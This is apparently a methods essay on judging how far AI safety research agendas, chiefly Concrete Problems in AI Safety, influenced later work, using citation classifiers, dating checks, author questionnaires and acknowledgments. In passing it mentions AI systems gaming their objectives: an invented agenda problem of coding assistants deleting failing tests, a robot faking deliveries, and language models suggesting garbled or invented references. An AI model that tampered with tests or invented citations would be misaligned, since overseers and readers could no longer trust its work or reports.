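Reading 3,661 citing papers by hand would take months, so a program that could do it would be useful. Valenzuela and colleagues built one of the first programs to separate important citations from incidental ones. It used a dozen clues, including phrases such as "we follow" and whether the two papers shared an author. When it was set to find 90% of the important citations, about 65% of the citations it flagged were important.

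That tool would have been useful for tracing algorithms, but it is poorly suited to agendas. If a student chose a thesis topic because of *Concrete Problems* and mentioned it once in the introduction, the tool would label the citation "incidental", because the thesis neither uses nor extends a method from the agenda.

Jurgens and colleagues tried to distinguish six functions of citations: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison and future work. Trained annotators labeled 1,969 citations in computational linguistics, and the resulting classifier achieved an average F1 score of 53 out of 100, which combines the share of real cases it finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The best earlier system they tested scored 41. Their "motivation" category covers any citation that illustrates a need for certain data, goals or methods, so it includes framing citations as well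 as citations to work that prompted the research.

Language models have since made classification easier and somewhat more accurate. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve open models on the same six functions. The best, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, scored about 61 with instructions and a few examples, and 68 after further training on labeled citations. On an easier dataset with three categories, it scored about 80 before the further training and 87 after it. Specialized systems had already reached 76.5 on the first dataset and 89.5 on the second. The models tested were small even then, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better.

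Newer models still sometimes disagree with human readers about how to classify citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash sort citations into supporting, contrasting and merely mentioning. Its agreement with the majority of three human annotators was 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to classifying citing sentences. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists use large AI models, drew on 522,248 citing papers and used language models to classify the citing sentences. The same method could classify every citation of *Concrete Problems*.

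The results would still have a problem, because developers usually train and grade classifiers on labels from outsiders, people who did not write the citing papers. For example, *A Comparison of DeepSeek and Other LLMs* (2025) compared five models on 3,000 citations that its own authors had labeled. A high score on such a test means that the model agrees with outsiders, and Willett's readers were outsiders too.

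Some evidence suggests that outside readers undercount the citations that motivated a paper. In *An Authoritative Approach to Citation Classification*, Pride and Knoth (2020) had 883 authors label 11,233 citations in their own papers, using nearly the same six functions as Jurgens and colleagues. The authors said that 9.9% of the citations had directly motivated their paper. Outside annotators had put only 5.0% of Jurgens and colleagues' citations in the motivation category, even though that dataset deliberately included extra examples of it. The two groups labeled different papers from different mixes of fields, which may explain some of the gap. Authors may also overstate the influence of the works they cite. But much of the gap probably exists because authors know about influences that the text doesn't reveal.

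Suppose an agenda motivated ten of the 100 papers that cite it, and outsiders recognize five of the ten. A classifier that scores 100% against the outsiders' labels will miss the other five. If the outsiders also mistake eight framing citations for real motivation, the classifier will too. It would then report 13 motivated papers, which is close to the true total of ten, but the agenda wouldn't have motivated eight of those 13. More training on the same labels wouldn't correct these errors.

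A more capable model might notice clues that human annotators overlook, but it can't recover facts missing from the paper, and it may give a false impression of certainty by repeating the same answer. Simons (2026), in *Scaling In, Not Up?*, gave GPT-5 a footnote from Chubin and Moitra's 1975 article on classifying citations. In the footnote, they write that Derek Price introduced a distinction, which Gilbert and Woolgar "then reiterated". Gilbert, who knew that he and Woolgar had not cited Price when they drew the distinction, later suggested that the footnote could be a quiet rebuke. In 30 runs on the footnote alone, GPT-5 consistently classified the citation as supplementary, one of Chubin and Moitra's milder categories.

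Simons then gave the model the full texts and asked for deeper interpretations, varying the instructions. It produced 450 hypotheses in 90 runs, and the wording of the prompt affected which readings it tended to produce. The hypotheses cited the same details as Gilbert but more often explained them as a way of tracing the idea's history than as a rebuke. Gilbert's reading may be wrong, and neither the model's stable first answer nor the 450 later hypotheses could settle whether it is. Anyone who uses a language model to code citations of an agenda should run it with several differently worded prompts and treat the passages where its answers change as unresolved.

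### References suggested by language models

Many researchers now use language models to suggest references and draft related-work sections. It is therefore no longer safe to assume, as the discussion above does, that the authors chose the reference and wrote the sentence. A model may cite a famous agenda that the authors have never opened.

Liu and colleagues tested what kinds of works language models choose to cite. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences containing citations, about 64,000 in all. Six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then had to write replacement sentences citing real papers. Each model saw the paper's title, the section heading, the sentences on either side of the gap and the number of works to cite.

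The models tended to choose works that were already highly cited. The papers GPT-5.1 chose had up to 3.6 times as many citations as those human authors chose for the same kind of citation, and for another model the ratio reached 4.5. This tendency was strongest in citations used to endorse a claim. It was much weaker in contrasting citations, where two models chose slightly less-cited works than the humans did, although all six chose older ones. These comparisons exclude references that Liu and colleagues could not match to a database, which made up about 60% of the worst model's suggestions. Many of the unmatched references were probably garbled or invented.

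The models also wrote more favorably about the work they cited. Human authors supported the cited work in 21% of citations and contrasted it with their own claims or methods in 19%. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 41% and 14%. When GPT-5.1 replaced a human sentence that drew a contrast with the cited work, the new sentence supported that work 29% of the time.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on published papers, since real authors can reject a suggestion and most will give a model more than two sentences of context. It also didn't test any agenda, but *Concrete Problems* is the kind of work these models tended to cite, old by the standards of the field and very highly cited. If a model needs a reference for the claim that side effects matter, the 2016 agenda is a likely choice. This would increase the agenda's citations but not its influence. It would also weaken the evidence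 from wording, because a phrase such as "building on the agenda" might come from the model's usual phrasing rather than the authors' recollection.

Citation counts may instead understate the attention researchers pay to newer agendas. Without searching the web, a model can't suggest a document published after its training data ends, so it won't suggest the 2026 Singapore document until later versions are trained on it. Until then, the older agenda could gain citations faster even if researchers were paying more attention to the newer one.

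A simple precaution is to code papers from before 2023 separately, since few researchers then had a capable language model to help them write. If background mentions of an agenda become much more common after that, help from these models is one possible reason. Another is that famous papers tend to become customary references.

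## Checking whether the project began before the agenda

An author who writes "we address the problem of scalable oversight posed in the agenda" may have started the project after reading the agenda, or may have been halfway through when the agenda came out. Dates can sometimes settle which happened, though they are much better at ruling out influence than at establishing it.

### How a project comes to answer an agenda

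A framing citation usually comes about when a team with a project already under way notices that a problem listed in an agenda resembles its own work. The agenda may have just appeared, or it may have been out for a while before a colleague mentions it. A few months later, the team opens its introduction with the listed problem, cites the agenda and presents its results as progress on that problem, but the experiments are the same ones it would have run without the agenda.

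Citing an agenda that appeared after a project began can help researchers reassure a skeptical reviewer or win over funders. When Open Philanthropy recommended *Concrete Problems*, anyone with a half-finished project on one of the five problems had a reason to describe it in the agenda's terms.

A shared vocabulary also helps readers find the work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), published nine years after the agenda, cites it and names one of its five problems in the title. The reference list also includes a 2020 paper on learning from "complementary labels", which mark a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. The project could have grown out of either literature, and the title would fit in both cases.

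Citing an agenda that appeared after the project began isn't necessarily dishonest. An introduction is supposed to explain why the results matter, and few readers expect it to recount how the project started. The project may still be a good answer to a problem the agenda lists. Sometimes the agenda also helps researchers understand their own work. Someone who has spent a year trying to stop a warehouse robot from faking its deliveries may learn from the agenda that this is called reward hacking. The citation becomes misleading when someone treats the introduction as a history of the project, for example by listing the paper in a grant report among the projects that the agenda started.

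### Finding the dates

To check the order of events, someone assessing an agenda can take these steps for each citing paper:

1. Find the date of the agenda's first public version. Amodei and colleagues posted *Concrete Problems* on June 21, 2016, and a revised version on July 25. Anyone who used the July date would wrongly conclude that a project begun in early July came before the agenda.
2. Find out who could have seen the agenda earlier. This includes its authors, their close colleagues, anyone they thank for comments, and people who heard them present a draft.
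3. Find the first version of the citing paper. Preprint servers keep old versions, and the conference version may be six months younger.
4. Look for earlier traces of the project, such as code history, talks, workshop submissions, grant proposals and blog posts by the same authors.
5. Compare the versions of the paper to see when the reference to the agenda first appears.
6. Estimate how long the experiments took, and count back from the earliest version that reports them.

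A dated record of a project shows that it existed by then, but the project may have started earlier. Many teams work in private and then upload their finished code to a new public repository, which hides its history, so a late first commit is hardly evidence that the project started late. An early first commit is still good evidence that the project was already under way. Grant proposals have a different weakness, because researchers don't always do what they proposed.

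If a paper first cites the agenda in its second version, most likely a reviewer asked for the citation or the authors found the agenda late. Either would mean the agenda didn't prompt the project. But authors often forget to cite work that influenced them, so a late citation is not conclusive.

### A paper posted six weeks after an agenda

In an invented example, an agenda goes online on March 3, 2025. One problem it lists is AI coding assistants tampering with the tests meant to check their work. Six weeks later, on April 14, a university team posts a paper on catching assistants that delete failing tests, and cites the agenda at the start of the introduction.

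The team says its experiments took five months, so they must have started by mid-November 2024, more than three months before the agenda came out. The code history, which starts on November 6, fits this timeline, as does a January 31 workshop submission that reports the main result without mentioning the agenda.

If nobody on the team had seen a draft, the agenda can't have started this project. But the code history also shows that on March 10 the team added an experiment with several assistants working together, which was called for in the agenda but missing from the workshop submission. This experiment takes up one of the paper's five results sections, so the agenda deserves credit for part of the paper, but not all of it.

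Now suppose one member of the team had attended a meeting on October 21, 2024, where the agenda's organizers handed out a draft. The code history begins 16 days later, so the dates no longer rule out that the agenda started the project. But the team member may have gone to the meeting because the team was already planning the work.

### What the order of events can prove

If a project began before anyone on the team had access to the agenda in any form, the agenda cannot have started it. The agenda may still have influenced the project later, by suggesting a different method or an extra experiment, or by giving a discouraged team a reason to continue.

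Even if the project began after the agenda, the agenda may not have caused it. The team may have carried out an older plan, responded to the same events as the agenda's authors, or learned of the agenda only while writing the introduction. The last possibility is plausible, since at least half of the answers about timing in the survey of 9,380 authors came from teams that learned of the reference only after starting their project.

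The same survey suggests that learning a project began after the agenda should raise the estimate only a little. The starting estimate was a 3% to 6% chance that the agenda had motivated any given citing paper. If half of the citing teams began their projects before they had heard of the agenda, ruling out their papers would double the chance for the rest, to between 6% and 12%. The increase would be smaller for a famous agenda, because people tend to hear about it sooner and the date check would rule out fewer papers. A publication date is also weaker evidence than the date a team read the agenda, since it shows only when the team could have read it.

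### A real case: learning from human preferences

At first sight, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) looks like the greatest success of *Concrete Problems*. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated agent and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the agent used the predictions as its reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. Amodei, Christiano and Ray noted in OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Learning from human preferences*, that a hand-written reward function produced a much less elegant backflip. The method is an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI later used to train ChatGPT.

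The experiments closely match a proposal in the agenda. To study scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues suggested training agents that see their reward only some of the time. The agents would start with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and then try Atari games, perhaps choosing when to ask for their reward. After that, a human could provide the rewards directly, and robot locomotion might suit this step. Christiano and colleagues used a pole-balancing task, several simulated robots and seven Atari games. People provided the feedback, and the program chose which clips to ask them about. The first version of their paper appeared on June 12, 2017, nine days short of a year after the agenda, and cited the agenda twice.

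Two of the paper's six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also co-written the agenda, so the citation alone does not show that a separate team read the proposal and carried it out.

#### Christiano's earlier writing

Amodei and colleagues say in a footnote that their discussion of agents with occasional rewards "draws heavily" on an informal essay by one of them, and they link to Christiano's blog. By his own account, Christiano first posted about training AI systems on human evaluations in 2015, the year before the agenda.

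Another essay from the blog is preserved on Arbital as *Efficient feedback*. The essay is about training systems to make decisions a human would evaluate favorably, which is difficult because people's feedback on one system may be of little use for training another. Christiano also discusses asking people for comparisons instead of scores, and using their time on the most informative cases. The 2017 method included both ideas.

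These essays need careful dating because other websites have reposted them. An index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, lists 41 posts and gives February 2, 2016, as the date of its last update. This is good evidence that the blog existed more than four months before the agenda, but it doesn't date any particular essay. The index also mentions a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, so Christiano did not need the agenda to get funding for this line of thought.

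Parts of the method are older still. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and others, from 2012 and 2014, and that they collect feedback in a way that closely follows a 2012 paper by Wilson and others. They mainly added scale, since the earlier work had dealt with much simpler tasks.

The idea therefore came before the agenda, but the project seems to have come after it. Christiano has recalled taking up the project when he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017. He considered using a program to simulate the human feedback, but Amodei, by then his manager, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration. Future use of human feedback was also discussed in the agenda, but Amodei had helped write it, so he didn't need to get the idea from reading it.

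#### What was already under way at OpenAI

On the day the agenda appeared, Christiano and Greg Brockman said in OpenAI's announcement that they had already seen some of its problems "being integrated into OpenAI Gym", the company's collection of test environments. This is another clue, but it does not prove that other people were working on the listed problems independently.

The remark shows only that the agenda's publication didn't start this particular work. John Schulman co-wrote both the agenda and the 2016 paper that introduced Gym, so the people adding the problems may have heard about the agenda while he and his co-authors were drafting it. Christiano and Brockman also didn't specify which problems they meant. The human-preferences team later ran its experiments through Gym, but the remark doesn't connect the 2016 additions with human feedback.

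#### How much credit the agenda deserves

The two citations are weak evidence that the agenda led to the research. In the introduction, Christiano and colleagues cite the agenda, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the concern that AI systems may pursue the wrong objectives. They cite the agenda again when describing an agent that learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Both citations are probably general background, since neither concerns scalable oversight or the experiments that the agenda had proposed. But two of the authors had helped write that proposal and may have seen no reason to mention it.

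The most plausible account is that Christiano's earlier thinking led to both the agenda's proposal and the experiments, and that publishing the agenda made little difference to whether the experiments happened. Even if it did make a difference, it may only have sped the field up. Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had expected RLHF to happen at some point anyway, and that his own work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration".

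The agenda may still have influenced the paper. Jan Leike, Tom Brown, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg hadn't written the agenda, but reading it could have influenced any of them. Leike, for example, had co-written a 2016 workshop paper about agents that are penalized for observing their rewards, which is close to the agenda's idea of an agent that asks for them. The workshop took place in December, more than five months after the agenda's release. The agenda could have prompted the work in that time, but the work could also have begun before the agenda came out.

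The agenda may also have helped assemble a team. In the interview Conn published on August 31, 2016, Amodei said that since he joined OpenAI, a number of people had told him they wanted to work on these topics. Some of them may have become interested because of the agenda. Dates alone can't show whether any of this mattered to the human-preferences project.

### When an agenda describes its authors' own plans

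In the same interview, ten weeks after the agenda came out, Amodei said that he and his co-authors intended to follow it with papers that tackled the problems in real systems, and that he was already working on this at OpenAI. When one of those papers cites the agenda, the citation is accurate and may be useful to readers, but it isn't much evidence that the agenda influenced anybody, because he and his co-authors had planned the work before they published the agenda.

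One response is to leave out every citing paper that shares an author with the agenda. This makes sense for counting how many outsiders the agenda reached. But it could remove some of the most important research the agenda affected, because writing an agenda may change what its authors do. When six people with different interests have to agree on a list of problems, some may become interested in one that a co-author suggested. They may also find it harder to drop a problem after announcing publicly that they will work on it. And publication can bring them money and colleagues they would not otherwise have had.

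It is better to count these papers separately, for example in three groups: those that share an author with the agenda, those by the authors' students and close colleagues, and those by everyone else. If the evidence that the agenda inspired the field comes mostly from the first group, it mostly shows that the agenda's authors carried out their own plans.

Affiliations help identify papers by colleagues of the agenda's authors, but they can differ between versions of the same paper. The first version of the human-preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues gives only a personal email address for Brown. The conference version lists him at Google Brain, where three of the agenda's authors worked when they wrote the agenda. Someone who looked only at the first version would miss that possible connection.

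Shared authorship means less when an agenda has many contributors. For example, someone who commented on the 2026 Singapore document's treatment of cybersecurity may have had no part in choosing its interpretability problems. It therefore helps to check whether the shared author worked on the relevant part.

Sometimes an agenda grows out of a project that its authors have already finished. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* sets out a research direction based on learning a reward function from a user's feedback. It appeared in November 2018, 17 months after the human-preferences paper, and Leike and Legg co-wrote both. If Leike or Legg had published another experiment on learning from feedback in 2019 and cited the 2018 agenda, the dates would be consistent with the agenda having caused the experiment. But the experiment might simply have continued the work they began in 2017,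 which had helped produce the agenda.

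## Asking the authors and reading the acknowledgments

Dates can rule out an agenda as the start of a project, but they can't show what a team would have done without it. That depends on what else the team was considering, which usually only its members know, so the obvious way to find out is to ask them. But researchers tend to be polite about work they have cited, and an interviewer who opens with "How did the agenda influence you?" will hear about influence even if there was little.

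### The order of the questions

It is better to begin by asking how the project started, without mentioning the agenda in the question or the invitation. The invitation can truthfully describe the interview as about how AI safety projects begin. The interviewer can then ask who suggested the idea, what the group was doing that month and which plans it dropped. If a researcher gives the agenda as the reason for the project without being prompted, that is much better evidence than the same answer after a hint. If she describes a failed experiment and a conversation at lunch, and remembers the agenda only once the interviewer names it, the agenda probably mattered less.

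After naming the agenda, the interviewer should ask the researcher when she first heard of it and when she first read any of it. She may have heard about it in a talk in June, started her project in July and opened the document in November to look for something to cite. The agenda could still have influenced the project through the talk.

The interviewer should then ask what else she could have worked on. If her other ideas were all about interpretability, the agenda may have moved her from one safety problem to another, which is displacement. If her only other idea was a slightly different way to stop a robot from breaking things, she would have done much the same work without the agenda.

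It is worth asking a researcher what she would have done if nobody had published the agenda, but only after she has listed her real options. The question is hypothetical, and people can probably answer it better with those options fresh in mind. "We'd have done it anyway" needs a follow-up question, because it could mean within a month or within five years, and with the same method or a cruder one.

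### A short questionnaire

When there are too many papers for interviews, a questionnaire can cover the same topics. This one draws on the surveys of authors and inventors described earlier and the interview studies described below.

1. How did this project start? Who suggested it, and roughly when?
2. What else were you considering working on at the time?
3. What, if anything, affected your choice of problem or method? Please include conversations, talks, online posts and funding as well as papers.
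4. Do you remember this document? (Yes, and I added the reference; yes, and a co-author added it; yes, and a reviewer or editor asked for it; no.)
5. When did you first hear of it, and when did you first read any of it?
6. How much, if at all, did it influence your choice of problem, your timing, your method and the way you presented the work? (Five possible answers for each, from "not at all" to "decisively".)
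7. If nobody had published it, what would you most likely have worked on over the following year?
8. Do you have an email, draft or proposal from the time that bears on these answers?
9. When you write a paper, do you cite only works you used, or also works that readers might find helpful?

The agenda first appears in question 4, so an online form should put the first three questions on their own page and prevent respondents from going back to change their answers.

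Small changes of wording can spoil question 6. Here are two versions of its first part:

- Leading: "How did the agenda inspire your choice of problem?"
- Neutral: "How much, if at all, did the agenda influence your choice of problem?"

The leading version of the question presupposes influence, so a respondent who felt none would have to contradict the questioner. "Inspire" is also a compliment, so it is awkward to answer "it didn't".

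It would be useful to repeat questions 4 to 7 for another reference from the same paper, and for a similar list of problems that the paper doesn't cite. The uncited list serves the same purpose as the uncited patents in the survey of inventors. If respondents say it influenced them nearly as much as the agenda did, they are probably overstating the influence of both. The order of the answer options can also affect responses, so Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some respondents the smallest influence first and others the largest.

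The open questions come first because checklists can steer people's answers. Brooks invited the researchers in his Iowa survey to add their own motives to his list of seven, and only two did. Harwood (2009) points out in *An interview-based study of the functions of citations in academic writing* that the list may have been good, but that the other researchers may also have settled for whichever listed motive came closest to their own.

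Anyone using a questionnaire should try it out in person first. Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019), in *Literature practices*, tested 35 questions in half-hour interviews with ten researchers at their own university. They then sent a slightly modified version to authors in psychology and education, and 112 responded, each answering about the process behind one recent article.

### What open interviews have found

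Harwood interviewed six computer scientists and six sociologists at a British university. He read a recent publication by each, highlighted the citations, and asked the author to explain what each one was for. He offered no list of reasons and let them give as many as they liked. They discussed 760 citations and gave more than one function for over half.

He sorted the answers into eleven functions. The most common among the computer scientists was "signposting", or sending readers elsewhere for background or detail. It applied to 117 of their 264 citations, but only 31 of the sociologists' 496. If AI safety researchers have similar habits, many of them cite an agenda mainly to point newcomers to background reading.

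"Building", or developing a source's ideas or methods further, is probably the function closest to a substantive citation. About 11% of the citations in each field did this. The match is mostly a coincidence, because 49 of the 54 cases in sociology came from a single article. Some of the computer scientists were also building on their own earlier papers.

In the interviews, researchers gave reasons for citing that a reader could hardly have guessed from the text. One sociologist described ceremonial citation well, saying there was "almost a sort of checklist" of people to credit in any area, which researchers work through to avoid looking silly. A computer scientist named his co-author in the text, where a numbered footnote would have been enough, because the co-author needed publicity to get promoted.

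Harwood asked what citations did in a finished text, not what started the research. Milard (2010), in *Les citations scientifiques*, came closer to asking how the research started. She interviewed 32 researchers at a chemistry laboratory in Toulouse, each about one paper. She went through the reference list with them and asked how they knew the people they had cited, then asked for the paper's whole history, including its funding, its peer review and the collaborations before and after it.

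One chemist told her about a four-page paper from 2003, which followed two earlier papers on the same subject and revived a collaboration with a researcher in Paris who had ties to the chemical company DuPont. He said work on the subject would have stopped if that researcher hadn't been so interested in the process. Nobody could have learned this counterfactual claim from the reference list, where the researcher is one of many names. The chemist may have been wrong, but he named a person and a turning point, so somebody could check. Ideally, an answer about an agenda would be this specific.

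Another chemist cited an American team because he admired it and hoped to make contact, which he did just after writing the paper. A young researcher might similarly cite an agenda because its authors run a laboratory she would like to join.

Such motives seem to be rare on their own. Tahamtan and Bornmann report, from a later article on the 32 chemists, that only 20 of their 1,410 references were purely social and that about a quarter of the authors they cited were strangers to them. *The Social Destinies of Scientific Papers* (Milard and Pitarch, 2023) describes a larger set of 130 interviews, in which researchers knew an author well for less than a quarter of the references. The chemists' personal ties mattered most when several references would have served equally well. This is often the case in the introduction to a safety paper, where any of three or four agendas could support the claim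 that the problem is important. Knowing one agenda's authors might determine which agenda a researcher cites without affecting the research.

### Why sincere answers can be wrong

People can be honest about their reasons and still be mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that when people explain why they did something, they are usually working out what would plausibly make someone act that way, rather than observing the cause in their own minds. Their explanation will be right if the real cause was noticeable and is something people expect to have that effect. Otherwise, it will probably be wrong.

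An agenda is memorable and a respectable reason for working on side effects, so a researcher may credit it even if she chose the topic because the person at the next desk had a simulator she could use.

Researchers can just as easily overlook an agenda's influence on them. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, who had people write essays arguing against their own opinions. Writing such an essay tends to change people's minds if they feel they chose freely to write it. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants gave their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered correctly. Similarly, someone who became interested in reward hacking by reading an agenda may sincerely recall having always been interested in it. There is no reason to expect these cases to cancel out the ones where researchers credit the agenda too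 much.

Other psychologists have disputed how far Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion goes, and a reanalysis of one of the experiments behind it found that people had some access to their reasons. Choosing a research project also takes longer than most decisions in a laboratory experiment and usually involves talking to people, so researchers should remember more of it. Still, it seems wise to trust what they say about events ("I read it on the way to a workshop in May") more than what they say about causes ("it convinced me").

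Authors also forget why they cited a source. Harwood asked for recent publications for this reason, but his interviewees had still written them a considerable time before the interviews. Some gave one reason for all the citations on a page, and two of the twelve said they had been citing "automatically".

Peiling Wang and Marilyn White avoided much of this problem by following a group of agricultural economists for three years, while they planned, carried out and wrote up their research. They also noticed that some cited only works that had played a substantial role in their research, while others cited broadly to help readers, which is the reason for question 9. Before a new agenda comes out, its organizers could similarly ask 50 researchers what they plan to work on over the next two years. When some of them later cite the agenda, there will be a record of their original plans, so nobody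 will have to rely on memory.

Courtesy may also distort the answers. In face-to-face interviews about a selection of the works they had cited, 87 researchers reported in nearly all cases that they had read the works carefully. But a high percentage of the researchers who answered Klitzing and colleagues' questionnaire admitted to reading selectively or citing works at second hand. The two groups came from different fields, so their habits may really differ, but people may also find it easier to admit to shortcuts on a form than to an interviewer.

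A researcher who knows an agenda's authors might rate its influence too generously. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe a study in which 50 psychologists and 49 biologists rated how important each reference had been to their papers. They gave higher ratings to works by people they knew. Those works may have been more useful, since it is easy to ask an acquaintance for advice, but the ratings may also have been partly a favor.

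Money is a stronger reason to exaggerate. If a funder backs an agenda and then pays for a study of its influence, a grantee whose funding runs out in six months has a strong incentive to say that the agenda changed her research. The interviewer should therefore work for somebody else, keep the answers anonymous and, if possible, wait until the funder has decided on the next round of grants. Harwood found that some of his interviewees openly admitted wanting to advertise their own work. That is encouraging, but people risk much less by admitting to some vanity than by admitting that they exaggerated in a grant proposal.

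Some researchers have an incentive to give the agenda less credit than it deserves. A doctoral student looking for a job, for example, may prefer to present her topic as her own idea.

### Emails, drafts and co-authors

Records from the time and separate interviews with co-authors can correct many of these errors. In an invented example, a student and her supervisor publish a paper on an agent that asks for help before risky moves, and cite an agenda that appeared on May 4. The student says she got the topic from the agenda, but her supervisor says he had suggested the topic months before the agenda appeared.

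The student finds the emails. Her supervisor offered her three topics on March 9, including this one. She chose it on May 20 and wrote, "There's a list of these now, so there might be money." She and her supervisor had each remembered part of what happened. The idea didn't come from the agenda, but the agenda is probably why she chose it over the other two. Without the agenda, she might have chosen another topic, and her supervisor might have offered this one to his next student. In that case, the agenda brought the project forward by about a year.

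An informal email is usually better evidence than a grant proposal, because people write proposals to please funders. But researchers don't email about every idea, so if the emails don't mention an agenda, that is only weak evidence that it had no influence.

It is best to interview co-authors separately, before they have compared notes. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they have been telling the same story in talks for years. Harwood found in related work that co-authors add and remove each other's references, so the person who cited the agenda may have had no part in choosing the topic. If there is time for only two interviews, they should be with whoever proposed the project and whoever wrote the introduction. Published interviews, such as those with the side-effects researchers Victoria Krakovna and Alex Turner, can sometimes fill in part of the history.

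### What acknowledgments add

Acknowledgments are useful for deciding whom to interview. In their own article, for example, Nisbett and Wilson thank five people, among them the psychologist Amos Tversky, for "innumerable ideas" as well as for criticism, and another ten for critiques of earlier drafts. You can't tell from a reference list who supplied ideas and who commented on a draft. But the note doesn't specify which ideas came from Tversky or how the article would have differed without him, so somebody would have had to ask.

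In a paper that cites an agenda, acknowledgments suggest follow-up questions like these:

| The authors thank | Why it might matter | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|
| One of the agenda's authors, for discussions | The ideas may have reached them before the agenda came out | When did you talk, and who raised the topic? |
| The organizers of a workshop | They may have seen a draft there | Were you already working on the problem when you went? |
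| A funder that backs the agenda | The agenda may have affected the research through the grant | Did you change your plans to fit the grant? |
| A mentor | The mentor may have assigned the topic | Did you choose from a list, and where did the list come from? |

Conferences with anonymous review generally have authors leave acknowledgments out of the submitted version, so it is important to check the final one.

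Studies of acknowledgments suggest that they record real help, including some that citations miss. In 2004, Lee Giles and Isaac Councill used a program to collect the acknowledgments from a very large set of computer science papers. The person thanked most often was Olivier Danvy, a specialist in programming languages who was not among the most cited. The economist Alexander Oettl later used the acknowledgments in an immunology journal to identify scientists who were unusually helpful to others. He found that after these scientists died, their co-authors produced as much work as before, but its quality declined. He found no such decline after the deaths of scientists who were very productive but only of average helpfulness. This is good evidence that helpful colleagues make a difference in general, but it can't show that any particular piece of help did.

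If a paper thanks one of an agenda's authors, we can be fairly sure that the researchers were in contact with that person, but not that the agenda caused the research. The agenda's author may only have commented on a finished draft. The influence may also have run the other way, since people who write agendas ask researchers which problems are worth listing. Even if a conversation did start the project, the document may have played no part. A researcher who got the idea over lunch with one of the agenda's authors would probably have got it even if the agenda had never been published. In that case, the acknowledgment is evidence that the person influenced the research and, if anything, counts against the agenda's influence.

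### Influence without a citation

All these checks start from papers that cite the agenda, so they can't find its influence on papers that don't. There may be a lot of it. The MacRobertses' estimate for the history of genetics implies that papers left more than two influences uncited for each one they cited. Individual papers cited between 0% and 64% of their influences. The MacRobertses published the count in *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986) and concluded that very little influence appears in bibliographies.

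Nicolaisen recounts that ten years later MacRoberts and MacRoberts considered the overall figure of 30% typical of every field they knew, including botany, sociology and psychology. They advised anyone who wanted to know what had influenced a piece of research to "head for the lab bench", watch the scientist at work and read the notebooks. They renewed the criticism in *The mismeasure of science* (MacRoberts and MacRoberts, 2018) and complained that people who use citations for evaluation had largely dismissed it.

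This estimate does not justify multiplying an agenda's citations by three. Authors may omit agendas less often than other influences, because agendas are easy to cite and their fame makes them hard to forget. If authors omitted agendas at random, comparisons between agendas would still be fair.

But some omissions follow a pattern. Merton pointed out that when an idea becomes common knowledge, people stop citing its source, and eventually many of them no longer know what the source was. He called this "obliteration by incorporation". An agenda could therefore lose citations because it made its problems familiar. Interviews won't help much, because a student who first met these problems in a lecture may not know where the lecturer got them. Asking the lecturer, or finding out who wrote the slides and what they were reading, would be more useful.

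AI safety probably has more uncited influence than most fields because so many of its ideas spread outside journals and conferences, including on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Somebody might summarize an agenda on a forum, a commenter might suggest an experiment, and a third person might run it and cite only the comment, or nothing. Even the 2016 agenda credited Christiano's informal essay in a footnote with a link, which an index of academic citations would probably miss.

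An agenda can also influence research through mentoring. Programs such as MATS pair newcomers with established researchers, who often suggest topics. If a mentor takes a topic from an agenda, the resulting paper may acknowledge the mentor without mentioning the agenda. Inside a company, a manager could redirect a whole team by copying two problems from an agenda into a planning document. The team might publish nothing for a year, or publish papers that cite only technical work. An outsider could learn about this only from the staff, who may not be free to discuss it.

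An agenda can also discourage people from working on a problem. Someone who reads that large laboratories consider scalable oversight a priority might decide that the problem will soon be crowded and work on something else. The agenda would have changed her research, but she would have little reason to cite it.

Anyone estimating an agenda's influence has to interview some researchers who did not cite it. Suppose there are 400 papers on the problems an agenda lists, and 100 of them cite it. If the agenda had a major influence on 20% of the citing papers and 5% of the other 300, it influenced 20 papers that cite it and 15 that don't. A study limited to citing papers would miss those 15, which are more than 40% of the papers the agenda influenced. The 5% figure is invented, and nobody will know the real one for any agenda without asking.

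To find researchers who did not cite the agenda, the evaluator can search for papers by subject instead of using a citation index. Participants in mentoring programs and people who wrote relevant forum posts are also worth including, since some of them never published a paper. The questionnaire needs little change for them, but question 4 should only ask whether they remember the agenda.

The sample of non-citing papers has to be fairly large, because influence will be rarer among them. If the agenda influenced 5% of them, a random sample of 30 has about a 21% chance of including no influenced papers, and a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance. An evaluator who asks authors about ten such papers and hears nothing about the agenda has learned very little, since that would happen about 60% of the time at the same 5% rate.

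## Looking for a cause shared by the agenda and the research

Interviewing researchers who never cited an agenda can uncover influence that doesn't show up in citations. It can also reveal that everyone was reacting to the same event, whether or not they cited the agenda. In that case the agenda and the research have a common cause, and the research might have been much the same without the agenda.

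Suppose a new model does something nobody expected. Several experts spend a week writing a list of questions about it. Other researchers who have seen the same behavior begin their own experiments, and when they publish four months later, many of them cite the list. In this case, the behavior led to both the list and the experiments. The citations depend on both, but the list did not cause the experiments.

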